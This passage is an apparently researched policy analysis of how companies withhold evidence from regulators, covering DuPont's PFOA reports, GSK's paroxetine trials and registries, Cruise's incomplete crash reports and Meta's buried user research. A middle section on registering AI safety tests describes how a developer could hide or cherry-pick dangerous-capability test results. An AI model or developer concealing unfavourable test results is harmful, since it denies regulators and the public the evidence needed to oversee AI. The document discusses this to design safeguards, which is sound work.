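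Daily penalties are meant to make a company pay more the longer it withholds evidence, but a time limit on lawsuits can have the opposite effect. An agency cannot sue over evidence it doesn't know about, so a company that keeps the evidence secret for long enough may escape most or all of the penalty.

Nakayama did not compare the penalty with DuPont's earnings from products made with PFOA. EPA estimated the economic benefit of the first four violations by its usual method for reporting duties, and found it much smaller than the penalty. That method presumably counts what a company saved by not preparing the report, rather than the sales it protected by not filing it. The $10.25 million penalty comes to about $520,000 for each year that DuPont stayed silent about the blood results. Leaving aside lawsuits by residents, DuPont would have saved money by staying silent if an earlier report had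 cost it more than that per year in lost sales, water treatment or changes at the plant. That is a small sum for a company so large that EPA saw no question about its ability to pay.

The case may still have changed how other companies behaved. Nakayama reported a significant increase in section 8(e) notices after the first complaint, and more voluntary submissions of information below the reporting threshold, but he gave no figures. If he was right, companies had been holding material they were willing to report once enforcement looked more likely.

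### An amnesty for late reports

EPA had already offered companies lower penalties for handing in unreported evidence. Under the Compliance Audit Program, which it announced in February 1991, companies searched their own files for information they should have reported under section 8(e), submitted it and settled. By 1996, 123 companies had settled, and the programme had brought in thousands of late studies. Several companies paid the largest amount, $1 million. At $25,000 a day, the penalty for failing to report a single study could in theory have reached that amount after 40 days.

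Even 2,000 studies would average 16 for each participating company, some 15 years after Congress created the duty to report. That points to a great deal of undetected withholding, but the count is a poor measure of how much was deliberate. Some studies may have gone unexamined, with nobody considering whether to report them until the audit. Companies also had reason to include borderline cases to protect themselves from later penalties. But the count omits evidence held by companies that stayed out of the programme, and any that participants still judged not reportable.

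DuPont settled its own late reports under the programme in October 1996, but EPA did not see the 1981 blood results until more than four years later. An amnesty reduces the penalty for admitting a violation, but it does little to get reports from a company that believes, or has persuaded itself, that it has not committed one.

The amnesty also weakened EPA's case over the tap water. During the audit, the agency was rewriting its guidance on contamination and issued notices, letters and waivers that left companies' obligations unclear. DuPont claimed that one waiver covered all reports of environmental contamination. The judge in the case, Barbara Gunning, said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. EPA agreed to count penalties for the water results only from 1992 to 1996, which reduced them to about $1 million before any further discount. The vague rules thus helped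 DuPont both when it decided not to report and when it later had to defend that decision.

### PFAS reporting in 2026

In December 2019, Congress required EPA to collect data on PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA, from every company that had made or imported them since 2011. According to Bergeson (2026) in *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*, the resulting rule of October 2023 covers uses, volumes, health effects, worker exposure and disposal. A company must report if it made or imported a PFAS, whether or not it thinks the substance is dangerous. Under such a rule, DuPont could not have justified leaving out its blood results by arguing that they did not show a substantial risk.

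The rule covers roughly 1,000 substances, and companies expected to spend nearly $1 billion on compliance. Reporting was due to begin in November 2024, but EPA moved the date to July 2025, then to April 2026, and then again in its *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period* (2026). Borst (2026), in *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*, attributes the repeated delays to an outdated EPA website that could not handle so many submissions. For the latest delay, EPA said that it also needed to answer public comments and finish revising the rule. Reporting must now start by 31 January 2027, or earlier if the revised rule takes effect soon enough. In August 2026 the Senate voted 48–50 against a resolution to undo the latest delay.

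The revision could also narrow the rule. In November 2025 EPA proposed exempting imported articles, byproducts, impurities, research chemicals and PFAS at concentrations of 0.1% or less. These exemptions would reduce the number of reports, but they would leave EPA without a routine way to learn where those PFAS are and what companies know about them.

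## Drug trials: making hidden studies visible by registering them

DuPont could leave its blood results out of an answer to EPA partly because the agency had no list of the company's tests to check the answer against. Medicine now has public lists of clinical trials. The antidepressant paroxetine shows what doctors could miss without them.

### What GlaxoSmithKline knew about paroxetine

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold paroxetine as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it only for adults, but American doctors are allowed to prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has not approved. In 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents.

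GSK had run three randomised, placebo-controlled trials in young people with major depression. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company for fraud over its handling of the results. His *Complaint* is one side's case, but it quotes GSK's own reports and memos.

| Trial (year of final report) | Effect on depression | "Emotional lability", paroxetine against placebo | What GSK made public by June 2004 |
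|---|---|---|---|
| 329 (1998) | No significant benefit on either main measure; some on three of five secondary ones | 6.5% against 1.1% | Journal article in 2001 |
| 377 (1998) | No significant benefit on any measure | 4.4% against 3.2% | Conference presentation in 1999 |
| 701 (2001) | Placebo did better on the main measure | 3.6% against 1.4%, while patients were coming off the drug or in follow-up | No journal article |

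GSK recorded suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", a label it also used for mood swings and crying. Across the three trials, events that may have been related to suicide were about twice as common on paroxetine as on placebo.

In a 1998 internal document, GSK set a target to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and limit the commercial damage. The document recommended publishing a full article only on study 329. When the article came out, a product manager sent it to the sales force with a note claiming "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents. GSK's replies to doctors who wrote about paroxetine in this period left out study 701. One reply gave the rate of emotional lability for patients on paroxetine in study 329 but not the much lower rate on placebo.

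GSK denied the charges. It said that regulators had all the paediatric studies and that it had "publicly communicated" data from each of them, according to Psychiatric News' *Drug Maker Charged With Fraud Over Paxil Marketing* (2004). The FDA did receive the three reports in 2002, when GSK applied to sell paroxetine for obsessive-compulsive disorder in children. But presenting data at a conference does little to inform family doctors who don't attend.

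Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) learned of the suicide risk only in May 2003, from a briefing document for a planned application. Within weeks it advised doctors not to give the drug to under-18s with depression. *No joy for MHRA but tighter rules for pharma following Seroxat probe* (Mansell, 2008) reports that GSK explained the delay by saying that no single trial showed a clinically meaningful increase in suicidal thinking or attempts, and that the pattern emerged only when the company pooled nine paediatric studies. GSK said the MHRA's own conclusions confirmed this. If so, part of the safety evidence was unexamined rather than withheld. That defence does not apply to the results on the drug's effectiveness, because the 1998 document shows that GSK already knew how poor they were.

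The MHRA investigated for four years and then decided not to prosecute. The law at the time did not clearly oblige a company to report safety information about uses outside a drug's licence. A later European directive made it a crime not to report adverse events from trials, but it did not cover trials outside the European Economic Area, and GSK had run most of the trials under investigation in the United States. As with DuPont, a vague duty to report protected a company that had read it narrowly. *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data*, a legal critique of the decision, put part of the blame on the regulator.

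### A register as a settlement term

GSK settled with New York in August 2004 for $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The payment was less than 5% of the $55 million it had earned in one year from US prescriptions of paroxetine to young people with mood disorders. The more important term of the settlement was a public register of GSK's trials, which *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (Dyer, 2004) called the first comprehensive one in the industry.

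The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* required GSK to post a summary of every study it sponsored that had finished after 27 December 2000. GSK also had to post older studies that mattered to doctors' decisions about drugs it was still promoting. For a drug already on sale, the deadline was eight months after the study ended, or ten if posting sooner would endanger a journal article. For a new drug, it was ten months after the first sale. GSK's chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years, and the attorney general could ask at random for the underlying reports and data.

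Researchers soon began using the register. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, a team requested the FDA's trial files on six antidepressants under the Freedom of Information Act. The files lacked the average improvement for nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit, and the team found the figures for four of those trials in GSK's register. In 2013 another team downloaded 371 summaries of paroxetine studies from the register for *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*.

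A summary still depends on how the company classified events. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes how researchers later obtained the original case forms for 34% of study 329's 275 participants. They reclassified some events from milder categories, such as mood lability, to suicidality, and concluded that the trial had shown the drug to be neither effective nor safe. Under the settlement, GSK had "sole discretion" over whether to give researchers full reports. The 2001 article has never been retracted. Its journal attached an expression of concern in 2025, and a judge has since dismissed a lawsuit seeking to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

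GSK's register also listed studies only once they were finished. If the company had left one out, nobody outside would have noticed, and the attorney general would have had to find the omission by spot check.

### What the FDA could see and doctors could not

The FDA had kept a better list of trials for years. A company that wants to use a trial to support an application must register it with the agency, set the methods in advance, and later report the results using those methods. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files to measure what was missing from the journals. They took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 adult patients. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the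 Freedom of Information Act. They then searched for an article matching each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

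Companies and researchers had left 31% of the trials unpublished. A doctor who read every published article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, whereas the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the authors presented a more favourable result as the main one, and in nine of these they omitted the original main result altogether. The published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of trials did.

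Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Companies may therefore not have withheld all of them, though the effect on doctors is the same. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, but by a smaller margin. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, cites an analysis of paroxetine's class of antidepressants in childhood depression. Several of the drugs looked worth their risks based on the published data, but only fluoxetine did once the unpublished trials were included.

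The FDA's knowledge was of limited help to patients because the agency approves drugs for sale, but doctors decide who takes them. Doctors had no reason to request a file on a trial that no journal had mentioned.

### Registration first, results later

Medical journals were the first to require registration of trials in general. According to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have since 2005 required sponsors to register a trial before the first patient enrols if they want to publish it. At that stage a company does not know whether it will like the result, so it has to register every trial it might want to publish, including those that will fail.

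In the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, Congress added a duty to post trial results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, a sponsor must register a covered trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government website, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The sponsor must also post summary results there within 12 months of the primary completion date, which is when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome.

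Suppose a company registers a trial of an antidepressant in 300 teenagers, due to finish in March 2027. The drug fails, and the company says nothing. Doctors would never learn about the trial without the registry, but anyone who checks the entry in April 2028 can see that the trial ended more than a year earlier and that no results have been posted. They still don't know the result, but they know which trial to ask about and who ran it. Since they also know that the company is withholding results, they can start to assume the worst, as economic models of disclosure predict. The entry also names the main outcome in advance, so a reader can catch a company that later promotes a different one.

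ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 entries by July 2024, but the Act does not cover most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The Act excludes phase 1 trials (the first small safety tests in people), observational studies and early feasibility studies of medical devices.

Reporting has improved a great deal where the Act applies and the FDA is paying attention. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* found that, among trials behind FDA approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs, sponsors posted results for 10 of 101 before the Act and all 41 after it. Of the trials without a positive result, 17 of 29 were unpublished or misleadingly published before the Act, compared with one of six after it. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* found that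 the share of high-risk heart device trials with posted results rose from 15% to 84%.

Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved less. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs by the later paper's count. Of the 30 trials listed, 22 had a number from a public registry, and all 22 reached a journal, although one article presented two negative trials as positive. Six of the eight trials without a number never reached a journal, and all six were negative. This doesn't prove that registration made the difference, since some of the unregistered trials may predate the journals' rule.

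### Blanks that nobody fills

A company seeking approval has a strong reason to comply, because it must certify in its application that it has met the registry's requirements. Compliance is much worse across all trials required to report results. DeVito and colleagues (2020) found that sponsors had posted results for about 64% of these trials and had met the deadline for about 41%.

The Act allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, if a sponsor has still not posted its results 30 days after a formal notice. The FDA usually sends a milder "pre-notice" first. Between 2013 and spring 2026, it sent 232 pre-notices and escalated to a formal notice eight times but imposed no fines, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott. The agency also did not publish a running count of who was late, but Oxford's Bennett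 Institute for Applied Data Science does. Its website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials by sponsor, with the number of days overdue, and adds up the fines that the government could have imposed.

The FDA became more active in 2026. On 30 March it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The agency had found results missing for 29.6% of the trials it analysed, but the law firm King & Spalding noted that it did not disclose the period its analysis covered. This makes the figure hard to compare with DeVito's. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). In Europe, sponsors post only 48% of results within the legal time limit,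 and the European Medicines Agency is bringing in new enforcement measures (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Key Finding*).

Weak enforcement also makes missing results weaker evidence that a company is hiding something. Some sponsors may be late only because a trial's funding ran out or a researcher moved on, and when roughly three in ten trials have an empty results page, a company withholding bad news can look like one of these sponsors.

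### Could AI developers register their tests?

An AI developer can also run a safety test, dislike the result and never mention it. A registry entry modelled on those for drug trials would fix several things before the test began:

- the exact version of the model
- the danger in question, such as help with making a biological weapon
- the tasks, the scoring and the number of attempts
- how hard the testers will try to draw out the model's abilities
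- the score that would count as alarming
- the date by which results are due

The developer could not then move the threshold after seeing the score, or run the test ten times and report the most reassuring attempt.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) sets out a related proposal, which she first made in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with a national government before deploying them in that country. They would disclose the computing power and data used to train each model, the tests they had run on it and what they knew of its capabilities and risks, and would face penalties for fraud or omissions. Business customers would also face penalties if they bought access to a model without checking its registration. That would give developers a commercial reason to register, much as the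 journals' rule gave drug companies one.

Hadfield's registry would record tests that a developer has already run, so it shares a weakness with GSK's. If a developer left out a bad result, no empty entry would show that it was missing. Requiring developers to register tests before running them would fix this, but only if they could not easily run tests in secret. Drug trials are hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that a company needs investigational status from the FDA before it can study a drug in people, and that hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know about the study too. An AI developer can run many tests on its own computers in an afternoon, without patients or outside observers. It could try a test in private and register a repeat only if the first score was good, whereas it would be expensive for a drug company to rehearse a trial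 on several hundred patients.

AI tests are also far more numerous than drug trials. Developers can run them automatically on each new version of a model during training, and registering every test separately would make the few that matter hard to find. A registry might instead cover only tests that bear on a decision, such as whether to release a model or let staff use it. A developer could also register a plan to run a fixed set of tests on every major version and report all the scores. An auditor with access to the automatic computer logs could then check whether any runs were missing.

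A developer can also retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards a week after testing it, whereas a drug's molecule is the same in the first trial and in the pharmacy. Carpenter and Ezell count the difficulty of defining the product among the main reasons why drug-style approval fits advanced AI poorly. With a 12-month deadline, results would often arrive when nobody used the model any more, so developers would have to report them before release and again after major changes.

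Carpenter and Ezell add that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them. The harms from AI are much less certain. A registry of planned tests cannot list a danger that staff discover by chance during other work, so a regulator would still need to require companies to report such discoveries.

Hadfield would keep the registry confidential to the government, which would protect trade secrets and keep test questions from other developers. But the FDA's list of antidepressant trials was also largely out of public view, and for years its existence did not correct what doctors read in journals. The Oxford researchers can count overdue trials only because ClinicalTrials.gov is public. One compromise would be to publish each entry's subject, developer and due date and give the rest only to the regulator. Even these details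 could reveal an unannounced model, so developers would probably ask to delay publication until release, as GSK's settlement allowed for new drugs. Models used only internally would then never appear on the public list.

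## Cruise's robotaxi crash: an incomplete account to regulators

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Police, firefighters and passers-by knew about the crash, and Cruise contacted the authorities within hours. But in its first briefings, the company discussed the dragging only with officials who had noticed it themselves.

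The fullest account of what happened inside the company comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors (GM) hired to investigate. The firm marked its report privileged and confidential, but a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered the company to submit it, and Cruise (2024) published and filed it that January. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators.

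### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her in front of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit the woman at about 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately it started moving again with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph before its final stop.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to the software's incorrect estimate of where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision rather than stay where it was. It was already in the outside lane, where it could have stopped, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this. The car stopped because one of its wheels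 was turning differently from the others.

Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. The dragging was therefore the most important part of the crash for judging whether the software was safe.

### What Cruise knew by morning

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. The car's full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28. By then Matthew Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, had worked out from other data that the car had moved again. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees. Managers discussed it at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45, which 109 people attended in total.

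Senior staff were preoccupied with the news coverage. Early reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise showed reporters a clip that ended at the impact and told them the car "came to a complete stop immediately" afterwards. The staff who drafted that line just after midnight didn't know it was wrong, but the communications team kept using it into the afternoon, after senior members had learned that it was. The team's head argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

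### What Cruise told each authority

Cruise briefed five sets of officials on 3 October. Wood presented at four of the briefings by video call, and the connection at his home was poor for the first three. The plan was to summarise the crash, play the full video and wait for questions.

| Authority | What happened on 3 October | When it received or saw the full recording |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Wood played the video over a faulty connection; nobody discussed the dragging | 3 October, perhaps with gaps |
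| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | The video failed or stopped before the car moved again | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | The two sides disagree about which video Cruise played | 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, and officials asked about the dragging | 3 October |
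| CPUC, which regulates passenger services | Cruise telephoned and did not mention the dragging | 19 October |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer about it. During the meeting, the video kept freezing or going blank. At least once, Wood paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone said that the worst thing to do with a pedestrian trapped under the car would be to move it. Accounts differ on who said this first, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had done that. Afterwards, staff marked the prepared answer "Not discussed".

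The DMV meeting is the most disputed. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended at the car's first stop and Cruise did not disclose any later movement. Several Cruise employees remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. Wood's media player history listed only the full version, but the meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. A forensic search of his computer could not settle which version he played. Quinn Emanuel thought he had probably played the full version, though the connection may have cut off the end. It added that the choice of video did not matter, because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging.

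Soon after that meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that her "bigger concern" was that none of the regulators had really noticed the car moving again after it ran over the woman. So at least one senior lawyer knew by midday what the regulators had missed, but Cruise did not call them to explain. A week later the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the impact. Cruise sent a nine-minute video from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the movement most clearly. It uploaded the 45-second recording only after officials objected.

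The CPUC and Cruise disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video during their telephone call. The Cruise employee said he offered and the commission's analyst declined, but she swore that he made no such offer. Cruise messages written before the dispute support his account. In its written answer on 19 October, Cruise enclosed the video and said the car had tried to reach a "minimal risk condition" by pulling out of its lane, but did not say that a woman was under the car.

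### The crash-reporting order

Cruise also had to report the crash in writing. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring named makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report certain crashes. Crashes involving automated driving were covered if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash caused injury or property damage. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the version in force in 2023 gave companies one day to report certain crashes after learning of them. They had to update the report on the tenth day, and again by the middle of the following month if they learned anything materially new.

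The crash itself triggered the duty to report, so Cruise could not decide that the matter was "not reportable", as DuPont had with PFOA. Cruise filed its first report on time, but it still chose what to write in the narrative, where the form required it to describe "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. The deputy general counsel, who did know, had to approve it. Reviewers changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding that the car then moved again and dragged her. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One colleague, referring only to her condition, replied that there were none. The paralegal thought this answer covered everything and filed the same narrative.

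Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM urged it to be more complete. One of Cruise's lawyers had argued that including the dragging was unnecessary because an upcoming recall notice would cover it. Some staff had believed that the order only required them to notify NHTSA of a crash, so the narrative could end with the collision. That reading is very hard to defend because the order uses the word "post-crash".

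### Why the video was not enough

NHTSA received the full recording about an hour before Cruise filed its one-day report, so Cruise could say it had hidden nothing from the agency. DuPont had made a similar argument about data already in EPA's files. Both companies knew which fact mattered and left the regulator to find it.

The dragging was easy to miss, even for Cruise's own executives. Its chief legal officer attended the DMV meeting but said he left without knowing about the dragging because he had been watching the officials' reactions. The vice-president who helped to brief the mayor's office noticed that the car moved again but not that it was dragging anyone. The movement appeared in one of nine small pictures, after a violent collision that drew most of the attention. Some Cruise staff thought that DMV officials had looked away in shock.

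The city departments did notice that the car had moved again after stopping. Their video played without interruption, and they watched it as many as six times. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved, and Cruise confirmed that it had. Regulators could therefore learn this from the recording if they had time to study it. But if Cruise had said that the car dragged the woman, they would have understood even over a poor connection, and NHTSA's staff would have known what to look for when the file arrived.

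### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best evidence against intent is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full recording the day after the crash and played it to city officials, who might easily have told the DMV. Before the NHTSA meeting, staff had also chosen the full version so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

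This is a better defence of the plan for the meetings than of the silence that followed. One interviewee had heard that a colleague who attended the DMV meeting said "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief after the meeting does not prove an earlier intention to deceive. That is fair, but people who were relieved that the DMV had missed something also knew it needed correcting. The firm was also working for Cruise and GM, and it had only one side's recollections of the disputed meetings.

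The U.S. Attorney's Office later announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that Cruise had accepted responsibility for something worse, giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". Prosecutors based the charge on the written report, whereas Quinn Emanuel's strongest evidence of good faith concerns the video. Cruise made the admission as part of a deal to avoid a trial, so no court tested what any particular employee had intended.

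NHTSA did not have to prove a lie to impose its civil penalty. A company is liable if it violates the reporting order, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so an incomplete report can lead to large fines. Lawmakers have since written false-statement rules for frontier AI developers into California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### The consequences

| Date | Who acted | Result |
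|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise | Filed a recall of 950 driving systems to change how they respond after a collision |
| June 2024 | CPUC | Approved a settlement with a $112,500 penalty |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting |
| 14 November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Agreed to defer prosecution for three years, with a $500,000 fine |
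| 10 December 2024 | GM | Announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business |

The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines, which came to about $2.1 million. The DMV suspended the company's commercial permit three weeks after the crash, without having to win in court first. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. Within days the company paused driverless service everywhere. In December it cut 24% of its workforce, and OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported that the chief executive and other senior executives had resigned.

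The CPUC's penalty was small by comparison. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000, while Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million. Prosecutors said they had been lenient partly because Cruise published its internal investigation, shared some privileged documents and no longer employed the people it held responsible. When GM closed the robotaxi business, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably only one of the causes.

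NHTSA's consent order also required Cruise to report information every 90 days that the agency had not been receiving: where and how far its cars had driven, material software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety.

### How the missing fact came out

For the DMV, the dragging was at first a case of unknown withholding, because officials didn't know there was a second movement to ask about. But they knew about the crash, which made the missing fact much easier to find than DuPont's blood results. Bloomberg News reported that the DMV learned of the movement from NHTSA, which had the recording. On 6 October Forbes published a local politician's statement that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. A Cruise engineer had already warned colleagues that anyone could work this out by comparing the company's footage with a social media video that showed where the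 car ended up.

The DMV could also ask for the right evidence without knowing what it would show. It requested footage from every camera, from a minute before the impact until police had the car's driving system disabled. Any gap in what Cruise supplied would be visible, as it was when the company left out some of the cameras. Such a request works only if the company has kept the recording and the regulator can check that it is complete.

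Less serious crashes attract less scrutiny. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA, it found four more that lacked necessary details about the driving system's role or performance. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, and Cruise amended the reports only as part of the settlement. When NHTSA opened its investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, its only sources for two of the four incidents it listed were social media posts.

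Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, NHTSA's reporting order has given companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report some crashes with only minor damage. Extra time might help a company that is still gathering facts, but Cruise's staff had known about the dragging for almost 11 hours when they filed the first report. The longer deadline also means regulators may wait several days for a written account to compare with the recording and with what other witnesses saw.

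## Meta's research and OpenAI's exit agreements: what insiders and court discovery revealed

Cruise's crash happened on a public street, so officials at least knew to ask about it. A company's research on its own users is usually not visible to the public, so outsiders will probably learn of it only if an employee tells them or it comes out in a lawsuit. Both happened at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the employee's disclosure helped bring about the lawsuits. At OpenAI, departing staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticised the company.

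### The documents Frances Haugen copied

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Meta (then called Facebook), copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The Journal began publishing stories based on the documents in September 2021.

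The best-known document was a 2019 slide, based on teenagers' own reports of how Instagram affected them, that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body-image problems, and that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. It also said that, for the 11 other problems in the study, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These are fair objections to how people quoted the slide, and a survey of this kind cannot show what caused the girls' problems. But outside scientists could have made the same objections two years earlier if Meta had published the work. Meta released two of the slide decks, with its own annotations, only after the Journal had written about them.

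Haugen could copy so much because Meta kept this research on an internal network that most employees could read. The company then restricted access, which made another leak harder but also hid findings from engineers who might have acted on them.

State attorneys general learned from the leak that Meta had research they could ask for, though they still lacked most of it. According to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), the newspaper reports led a bipartisan group of them to investigate Meta, and 29 states were part of the resulting federal case.

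### Research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on evidence that current and former Meta staff had given Congress about the company's virtual-reality products. *Google's Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight, summarises the allegations that Meta deleted or buried evidence that children were unsafe, used lawyer-client confidentiality to conceal sensitive research, and told researchers to avoid words such as "illegal".

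Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee the day after the report. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenage boy said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his manager ordered him to delete the recording and the written record of the boy's account.

Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It also said privacy rules require it to delete data collected without a parent's consent from children under 13. Those rules could justify deleting a recording, but Meta could still have kept an anonymous note of what the family reported.

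If Sattizahn's account is right, this evidence is harder to recover than the body-image research. Haugen could copy the slides because Meta had kept them, but employees can't leak a recording that no longer exists, nor can a court compel a company to produce it. According to the Post, Meta's lawyers tightened their control of research after Haugen's disclosures, so the company may have responded to her leak by writing less down.

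### The study of people who stopped using Facebook

Discovery produced stronger causal evidence than the slides did. In late 2019, Meta started a project code-named Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen, according to Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025). The researchers had people stop using Facebook and recorded how they felt, rather than asking them what they thought Facebook did to them. After a week, participants reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

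The result became public in November 2025, in an unredacted brief from school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the districts say Meta called off further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. A staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping quiet about the results to the tobacco industry's conduct. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed.

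His objection has some merit. Participants knew they had left Facebook, so those who had read that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better and reported that they did. Choosing at random who leaves does not remove this problem. But if researchers suspect such a bias, they can measure people's expectations, change the comparison group or publish the result with a warning.

Meta later took part in a study with a better comparison group. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks around the 2020 US election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. Because everyone had agreed to leave for a while, expectations should have differed less between the groups. Staying off Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by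 0.06 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram by 0.04. These average effects are small but in the same direction as Mercury's result.

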